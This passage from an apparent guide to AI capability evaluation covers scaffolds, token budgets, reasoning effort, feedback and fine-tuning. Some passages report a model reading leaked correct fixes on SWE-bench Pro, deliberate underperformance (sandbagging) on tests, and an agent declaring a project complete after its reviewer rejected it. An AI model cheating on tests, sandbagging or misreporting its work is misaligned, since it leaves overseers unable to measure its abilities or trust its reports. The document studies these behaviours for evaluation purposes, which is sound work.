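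Time limits need a similar check, since a trial that hits the limit may already have been failing. In Liu and Han's runs of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on the hard tasks, 12 trials ran out of time. With a limit about six times longer, none did, but the model solved only 32 of 89, up from 31.

### The GAIA experiment

Starace's June 2026 experiment found that the choice of scaffold can change a model's score by up to 28 points. It used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2 of GAIA, a web-browsing benchmark with three difficulty levels. Five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds: the simple loop, the planner with an actor and a rater, and the planner with an executor. Of the 6,255 planned trials, 5,907 finished without an error.

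The table gives Level 2 accuracy in per cent. The first four columns of figures exclude trials that ended because of a software fault, and the last column counts those trials as failures.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Gap | Gap with errors as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
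| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

An evaluator who used only the simple loop would have put Opus 4.7 at 56%, when another scaffold got 84% out of it.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, excluding trials that errored. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap. One possible reason is that Opus already does nearly as well as it can on the easier Level 1 questions, so a better scaffold can add little there.

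The sizes of the gaps are much less certain than they appear in the table. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so it would be positive even if the three scaffolds were equally good. Judging by the margins of error for GPT-5.5, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points, so its actual gap of 5.8 points is weak evidence of any effect. Opus's 28-point gap is much larger than chance would explain, but the experiment had four other weaknesses.

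The simple loop had a browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. This could also explain why the simple loop made 22 tool calls per trial at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the others. Comparing the two planning scaffolds is fairer because they had the same tools. Their scores differed by only 1 to 4 points for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5, but the planner with an executor scored 11 points higher with Gemini and 26 points lower with Haiku.

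GAIA's marking program compares short answers. The two planning scaffolds had new prompts that required a bare answer in the specified format, while the simple loop kept the default prompt, so some of their gain may come from formatting.

The original plan was to let the models reason before answering, but Starace turned reasoning off to control costs. A written plan may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, the gaps would shrink with reasoning on. Liu and Han found a related effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Turning reasoning off lowered its score by 11 points in the bare loop but made no detectable difference in Claude Code or OpenCode.

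All the incomplete trials were of Claude models, and most were cut short by a fault in handling web pages. For Opus at Level 2, this fault ended 43 of the 258 trials with the planner, actor and rater, and none in the simple loop. The gap is 14 points if all 43 count as failures and 31 if they all count as successes. The 28-point figure assumes they would have succeeded at the same rate as the others, which is too favourable if the fault mainly affected questions that needed a lot of browsing.

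### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. Companies had put far more work into the commercial coding scaffolds Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than METR had put into its scaffolds, and had tuned them to their own models. METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct loop, and the time horizon of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe.

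METR compared the results with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, so the two were about even. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so it looked somewhat worse, but the difference wasn't significant. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major gains from the commercial scaffolds either.

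The trajectories suggest why. Developers mostly use these products interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script but forgot to have the script print the results.

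METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds, but it could have missed a moderate one because its time horizon estimates have wide margins. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty. METR also describes its connections to the two products as rough, and it tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit that scaffold better. Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result for Claude Code. Preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed better for that model.

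### What could reconcile the two findings

METR compared scaffolds that all let the model run code, and it debugged them first. It read trajectories where the commercial scaffolds did much worse, found that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of spaces and line breaks, and rescored those answers. Starace's simple loop differed from the other scaffolds in its tools and instructions as well as its structure. The most likely explanation is that working scaffolds with similar tools give similar scores, while a missing tool or a poor fit between model and scaffold can lower scores a lot.

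Liu and Han's October 2026 study supports this. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run. Switching models changed 26%. On a further 445 tasks, most differences between two scaffolds running the same model were within 5 points.

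The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, which scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. OpenCode limits the length of a single reply and doesn't ask the model to continue after cutting one off. This ended 34 trials, 33 of which failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 trials but asked the model to continue, and only one trial ended that way. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its successes from 86 to 99 of 146 trials. This suggests that the limit was a cause, but the increase isn't quite statistically significant.

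*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, with one trial per task. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B scored 26% in Goose and 34% in Nanobot, but between 58% and 65% in the other five scaffolds. The gaps for the other nine models partly reflect chance. If each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the best and worst of seven equally good scaffolds would typically differ by about 4 points.

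The choice of scaffold affected stronger models in this study too. Their average scores varied less between scaffolds, but the share of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol completed in full still varied by 9 percentage points.

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, and *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

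### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A new scaffold can change every score without changing the order of the models. METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the same tasks under the old set-up, but the order of the five models stayed the same. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three leading models ranked in the same order in each of three scaffolds on long AI research tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that scaffold changes roughly preserve rankings but not scores. The reason it gives is that, on a hard benchmark, it is difficult to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one.

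That argument doesn't hold for the order of models with similar scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites six leading models whose scores span only 4.9 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold, so an ordinary scaffold effect could reorder them. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models follow a bank's conduct rules. One model ranked first when a second step reviewed its answers, and last when it had to search for the rules. The margins of error overlap, so this result suggests that the scaffold can change the ranking but doesn't establish it.

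In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show that how much models' relative results depend on the scaffold varies greatly between benchmarks. They applied generalizability theory, with scaffolds in place of prompts, to results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent tests. Their "inter-scaffold reliability" is roughly the correlation between models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

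With plenty of tasks, a ranking's reliability grows with the number of scaffolds just as it does with the number of prompts. If one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.85, two give 0.92, so a second adds little. If one gives 0.15, two give 0.26 and five give only 0.47. More tasks would hardly help, since Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

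All this concerns claims about models. If the claim is about complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, how well the model and scaffold work together is part of what the buyer gets. Hardy and colleagues found that the same benchmarks rank complete systems very reliably, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99.

### Scaffolds built by a stronger model

An evaluator can also ask a stronger model to write the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for GPT-5.4-mini on four benchmarks about what characters in a story know and believe. Each builder model received 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions and revised it. The best scaffold raised average accuracy from 49% to 91%.

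Most of the gain came from moving work from the model to ordinary code. The scaffolds sorted questions by type, tracked who had seen what, and forced answers into the right format. On one benchmark, BigToM, the builders found rules that could determine the answers. A score of 91% in such a scaffold fairly measures the whole system, but much of the ability may be the builder's rather than the model's.

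To check whether a score reflects the model's ability or the scaffold's code, evaluators can put a much weaker model into the finished scaffold. If the score hardly falls, most of it comes from the code. Evaluators can also let the tested model build its own scaffold, so that no outside ability enters. The combined result can still matter for misuse, because someone might use a strong model that refuses a dangerous task to write general-purpose code, then run that code with a weaker model that refuses nothing.

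### Choosing a second scaffold

A sensible first scaffold is a simple loop with a shell, file access, a way to shorten long histories, and whatever internet access the claim allows. The most informative second scaffold is one that could fix the failures that remain after the evaluator repairs the first.

| Failures in the first scaffold | What to try second |
|---|---|
| The model forgets early findings, or trials outgrow the context | A scaffold that summarises the history differently |
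| A rash action ruins a promising trial | Parallel proposals and raters |
| The model submits answers without checking them | A rater that reviews the answer |
| The model wanders without a strategy | A planner that can revise its plan |
| The model handles the tools clumsily | The developer's own scaffold |
| The model lacks information it could look up | The same scaffold with another tool |

If the failures show no pattern, the developer's own scaffold is a good default, because it differs from a simple loop in many ways and users have access to it. The evaluator should adapt it for a test with no user present, as METR did by telling the agent how many tokens it had left. Tools, budget and machine limits should match the first scaffold's, unless the evaluator wants to test their effect.

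The evaluator should also repeat the first scaffold as a control. If 13% of outcomes change between any two runs, split evenly between gains and losses, the second run will solve tasks that the first one missed, equal to about 6.5% of all tasks, even if both runs use the same scaffold. Counting every task that either scaffold solved would credit the second scaffold with gains that come only from a second attempt.

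A few dozen tasks are enough to expose a badly broken pairing, such as Qwen3.8-27B with Goose, but not to detect a modest difference. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 445 tasks.

One scaffold is enough if the model has already succeeded and the claim is only that it can do the task. One is also enough for a product whose scaffold is fixed, and usually for ranking models that are far apart on a benchmark where scaffolds are known to agree. Close rankings need at least two, and so does any claim that a model cannot do something. For example, an evaluator who tested Opus 4.7 on GAIA with only the simple loop would have missed between 14 and 31 points, and could not have detected this from the score.

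## How large a token budget and how many submissions to allow

Once the scaffold works, the evaluator has to decide how many tokens a trial may use, how much the model reasons at each step, and how many answers it may submit. One set of long trials also shows roughly what the score would have been at every smaller token budget, so comparing budgets takes fewer trials than testing each one separately.

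### Drawing the whole curve from one set of trials

A score at one token budget is one point on a curve that rises as the budget grows. To draw the curve, the evaluator gives every trial a large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first produced a correct answer. Call that number κ<sub>*i*</sub> for trial *i*. At a budget of *t* tokens, the trial counts as

*S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = 1 if κ<sub>*i*</sub> ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

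and the score at that budget is the average of *S*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) over all the trials. Suppose ten trials have budgets of 10 million tokens each. Six succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 3, 6 and 8 million tokens, and four never do. The score is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

Every point on the curve comes from the same trials, so chance differences between runs can't distort the comparison between budgets. For this reason, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives scores at seven budgets from one set of outputs.

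A trial that runs out of tokens shows only that success would have needed more than the limit. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats unfinished agent trials as censored rather than failed. The evaluator should at least record which failed trials hit a limit.

The curve doesn't show exactly how the model would perform if it were told it had a small budget. *ScienceIDE* (2026) notes that its own curves are not reruns under shorter limits. A model told it has only 1 million tokens may skip some checks and submit earlier, and do better or worse as a result. If the claim concerns a product with a small fixed budget, the evaluator should run some trials at that budget.

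### Gains beyond the usual budgets

In a June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen and colleagues drew these curves for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They tested six models on the five main benchmarks, with five trials per item under each of two feedback conditions. The data for the other two benchmarks, which test cyberattack skills, came from earlier AISI evaluations of an overlapping set of models.

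All the main trials used one simple loop at high reasoning effort. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a second language model ended the trial if the first submitted the same answer three or more times in a row.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from what published evaluations usually allow to the much larger one in the study. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest one. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

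| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain and spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

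Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench contains medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. On Humanity's Last Exam and the 12 FrontierMath items, the spread across models is nearly as large as the gain, so some models gained far more than others.

Terminal-Bench's total gain was small only because the budget rose by just over a third. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same work, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. A reported gain from extra tokens is therefore hard to interpret without the starting budget.

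Scores on HealthBench hardly improved even though the token budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question from memory has little to check its answer against.

### Why newer models can lose more from a small budget

Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks, which need less than 1 million tokens each, and 50 long ones, which need about 5 million each. An older model can solve 30 of the short tasks and 2 of the long ones, and a newer model can solve 40 and 30. With 10 million tokens per trial, the older model scores 32% and the newer one 70%. With 1 million, they score 30% and 40%. The smaller budget lowers the newer model's score by 30 points but the older model's by only 2, because the older model fails almost all the long tasks even with the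 larger budget.

In AISI's data, agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. An agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on an hour-long one, although individual tasks vary a lot. The Last Ones, one of the two cyber benchmarks, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

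In McFadyen and colleagues' study, newer models gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in budget on three of the six benchmarks compared: FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and a set of 71 short hacking challenges. On the other three, newer and older models gained about the same amount. Newer models also tended to need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so a small budget limits them less than it otherwise would. Because the difference in gains varies by benchmark, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every newer model's score.

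A small budget also distorts estimates of the speed of progress. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's 50%. For the best models in its mid-2026 analysis, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Time limits can reverse a ranking in the same way. In *ScienceIDE*, a test of scientific programming, the agent Astra had solved 49.6% of tasks after ten minutes and the agent Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Someone who needs quick answers should prefer Astra, but the ten-minute scores would mislead anyone asking which agent can solve more tasks.

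### A test for the plateau

The curve has reached a plateau when a larger budget adds almost nothing to the score. McFadyen and colleagues test for this with the gain from the last doubling of the budget, rescaled to a tenfold increase:

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit)/log<sub>10</sub>2

The divisor is 0.301 because a doubling is about 30% of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. They count the curve as flat if *g* is below 1 percentage point.

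Suppose the limit is 10 million tokens. Model A scores 61.0% at 5 million and 61.2% at 10 million, so *g* = 0.2/0.301 = 0.7, and its curve counts as flat. Model B scores 48.0% and 49.5% at the same budgets, so *g* = 1.5/0.301 = 5.0, and its curve is still rising. Model B's 49.5% is a lower bound on what it could score with more tokens.

On Terminal-Bench, all six models' scores were still rising at 10 million tokens, and on the hacking challenges, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On The Last Ones, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

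The threshold is strict for the amount of data most evaluators have. A *g* of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 100 items and five trials each, the curve passes as flat with one late success, which adds 0.2 points, but fails with two. With 12 items and five trials each, a single late success gives a *g* of 5.5, so the curve passes only if there are none. Even with no late successes in those 60 trials, the true gain could still be about 5 points. The evaluator should therefore report the number of late successes along with *g*.

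### Limits that produce a false plateau

A curve can also flatten because something other than the token budget stopped the trials. Suppose each trial has a budget of 10 million tokens but may take only 100 turns, and each turn uses about 20,000 tokens. Every trial ends by around 2 million tokens, so the scores at 5 million and 10 million are identical, *g* is 0, and the model appears to have reached its limit. To catch this, the evaluator can count how many trials were still running at half the token limit. If only 5 of 200 trials were, the last doubling could have added at most 2.5 points, however capable the model was.

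Time limits, which are common, have the same effect. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in the scaffold Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the standard limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold, and the longer limit closed that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5, which suggests that Codex's advantage came mostly from speed.

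Some tasks need time because the agent has to wait for results. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks of suitable difficulty for another model, and it can find out how difficult a draft is only by running that model on it. Increasing the time limit from 45 to 180 minutes raised Kimi K3's score from 0.184 to 0.541.

The model may also stop by itself. In McFadyen and colleagues' trials without feedback, 94% on FrontierMath and 98% on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. The rest ran out of tokens. A flat curve on those benchmarks shows that the models had stopped producing new answers in this scaffold, and another scaffold might have kept them searching.

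Agents on long projects can give up even earlier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each left more than half of their API budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Evaluators can have the scaffold prompt the model to continue, as long as they use the same prompt for every model and mention it in the report.

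### When a rising curve is misleading

METR had the opposite problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with a budget of 8 million tokens. The curve showed no clear plateau, and METR suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens than METR's own scaffolds. But the scaffold told the agent how many tokens it had left, and an agent that is about to run out may submit whatever it has. These hurried submissions can make the curve rise just before the limit, whatever the limit is.

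METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. This is one model on one set of tasks, but it shows why, when a curve is still rising at the token limit, it is better to rerun the evaluation with a higher limit than to extrapolate.

Many trials can hit the token limit even when a larger budget would barely help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed trials on the hacking benchmark Cybench, yet much larger budgets brought almost no improvement. Reading a few of those trajectories would show whether the model was making progress or repeating the same steps.

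### How high to set the limit

Evaluators often report the score at which the curve of score against token budget plateaus, but that score is undefined if the curve never flattens, as METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring ability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in two simulated attacks, and multiplying the budget by the same factor added a similar amount of progress each time. In such cases the evaluator has to base the token limit on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a novice couldn't use a model for an attack, the limit is the number of tokens a novice could afford, and the evaluator should publish the curve up to that point.

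A large token budget may cost less than it sounds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that the average trial with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of the tasks. The total cost of an evaluation is high mainly because it needs many tasks and several trials of each.

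AISI's partner in that work, the security company Irregular, suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all trials divided by the number of successes. This suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is affordable, but it is a poor way to find the most a model can do. Suppose 100 trials at a budget of 5 million tokens cost $200 and produce 40 successes, while 100 trials at 10 million cost $320 and produce 50. The cost per success rises from $5.00 to $6.40, so this method would choose the smaller budget and miss ten successes, probably on the hardest tasks.

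For questions that the model answers in one reply, a generous token limit costs almost nothing, because providers charge only for the tokens a model uses. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that raising the limit on a reply from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In a separate test with 1,319 questions, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens corrected no answers and made one correct answer wrong, and the average reply grew by only 2.9 tokens.

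### Reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort usually raises the score, but unlike a larger token budget, it changes what the model does from the first step. The evaluator therefore can't work out the low-effort score from high-effort trials and has to run each setting separately.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks at every setting they could afford. The table shows some of their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition.

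| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, AIME 2026 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Pro, original | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Pro, corrected | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

Turning reasoning off badly under-elicits Terra on AIME. On Terminal-Bench, Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. Each task had only one trial per setting, so chance could easily produce this split. When Sun and colleagues examined four repeats on another coding benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would predict.

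The last two rows show that effort can also change how much a model cheats. The original SWE-bench Pro environment contained the history of each software project, including the correct fix. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Raising effort from low to extra-high added 16 points in the original environment and none in the corrected one, though with 44 tasks a modest real gain could have gone unnoticed.

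The effect of higher effort also varies by model and task among newer models. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, going from high to extra-high effort raised the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models by 1.9 to 11.5 points. *CaveBench* (2026), which asks models to work out how a physical device behaves from images, found that high effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy rose smoothly with effort on eight reasoning benchmarks but was only loosely related to effort in coding scaffolds.

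Extra reasoning can hurt performance when time or context is tightly limited. In *Bench the Weights* (2026), agents have 25 minutes to repair a damaged neural network. On nine problems, Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at its highest setting. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high effort, which looks more like noise than an effect of effort. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 trials that filled the model's context came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter context than the other models and fills it sooner at high effort.

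For a claim about the most a model can do, it makes sense to compare the two highest settings on the tuning set, with several trials per item and limits high enough that runs at either setting rarely reach them. If the difference is within the noise, either setting will do. A claim about ordinary use should be tested at the setting users have, which is often the default.

### Repeated submissions and feedback

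Allowing several submissions usually raises the score, and telling the model whether each one was right can raise it further. McFadyen and colleagues tested multiple submissions with and without this feedback. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try another approach. With feedback, the model was also told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the trial.

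The table shows the gain between the first submission and the best result after any number of submissions.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 and 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 and 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 and 5 |
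| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 and 3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 and 3 |

With feedback, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly doubled, from about 24% to 50%. Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on that benchmark and SWE-bench Pro.

Even the gains without feedback depend on an answer key, because a trial counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. A person who can't tell which of twelve answers is right doesn't benefit from having a correct one among them. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench. Scores didn't fall on SWE-bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

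One set of trials without feedback gives all three scores (first, last and best) if the evaluator saves every submission. Testing with feedback requires a separate set, because telling the model that an answer is wrong changes what it does next.

### When feedback is realistic

A test should include feedback if the people the claim is about would have it too. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker finds out immediately whether an exploit has given them access to the server, and a mathematician with a proof checker can reject a hundred wrong proofs with almost no effort.

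In many evaluations, the feedback comes from an answer key or hidden tests that no user has. Someone who asks an expert question usually asks because they don't know the answer. In the log-file example, the user can see whether the program crashes, but not whether its count agrees with the hidden tests. Telling the model that it failed those tests would give it information it wouldn't have in real use. The evaluator could instead let the model write and run its own tests.

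Feedback also rewards guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 20, a model that knows nothing about the subject will find it within 20 submissions. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

The evaluation should also allow as many submissions as the real situation would. A login page may lock an account after three wrong passwords, and a failed laboratory experiment may waste a month. For an ordinary exam-style benchmark, one submission is the natural limit. When checking an answer takes little time or money, the limit can be high, but the report should still give the score after the first submission.

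The same caution applies to retrying at higher effort. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first attempt failed an external check. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of tasks this way, compared with 83.0% when it used the highest effort throughout, and the cost was 17% lower. This is a sensible way to use a model when a reliable check exists, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of effort, because failed tasks got a second attempt and the comparison allowed only one.

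### One long trial or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for an item can use them on one long trial or divide them equally among three short ones. Short trials help when the model sometimes starts badly and needs a fresh start. If the long trial succeeds 60% of the time and each short trial succeeds 40% of the time, three independent short trials will include at least one success 78% of the time. But if the task takes at least 4 million tokens, all three short trials will fail.

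McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at each benchmark's full budget. The scores for ten short trials are pass@10, so they apply in practice only if someone can recognise a successful trial.

| Benchmark | One long trial | Ten short trials | Total budget at which ten trials pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
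| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget across several trials helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a model can complete an attempt in few tokens. On the others, each trial needs enough tokens to finish the task before extra trials are useful. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long trial.

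The HealthBench gain is probably too large. A language model marks the answers on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and its marks differ from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. These errors go in both directions, so they cancel in an average, but pass@10 needs only one mark above the threshold of 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues' argument that the errors cancel therefore doesn't hold for pass@10. An answer that deserves 0.25 would get a mark above the threshold about 29% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. Errors on the same question are probably similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the pass@10 score. Humanity's Last Exam hardly has this problem, since its marker accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers.

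*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 hard coding tasks, and its results depended similarly on budget. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its code in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the agent solved 93% and picking the best answer solved 78%.

An evaluator doesn't have to choose in advance between one long attempt per item and several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the results for short trials from the long ones by counting only the successes that came within the shorter limit. An evaluator can therefore use five or ten full-length trials per item to measure how the model does with one long attempt and to estimate how it does with several shorter ones.

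## Fine-tuning, and models that may hold back

Changing the prompt, scaffold, budget or number of trials doesn't change the model. Suppose the model in the log-file example can handle the odd dates, but its training makes it write faulty programs whenever a task looks like a test. It would fail even with a better prompt, a computer or 10 million tokens. An evaluator who saw the same low score under eight conditions would probably take the agreement as strong evidence that the model can't do the task, although all eight failures had the same cause.

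Researchers call this deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it could arise. A developer may try to delete a dangerous skill but only hide it, or someone may train a model to fool evaluators, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. A model may also recognise a test and underperform because of the consequences of a high score. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform, so it is better evidence of whether evaluators could cope with sandbagging than of how common it is.

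The main remedy is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the task and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

### Models with a known hidden skill

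To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose hidden skill they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the elicitation method has to reach that score without the password.

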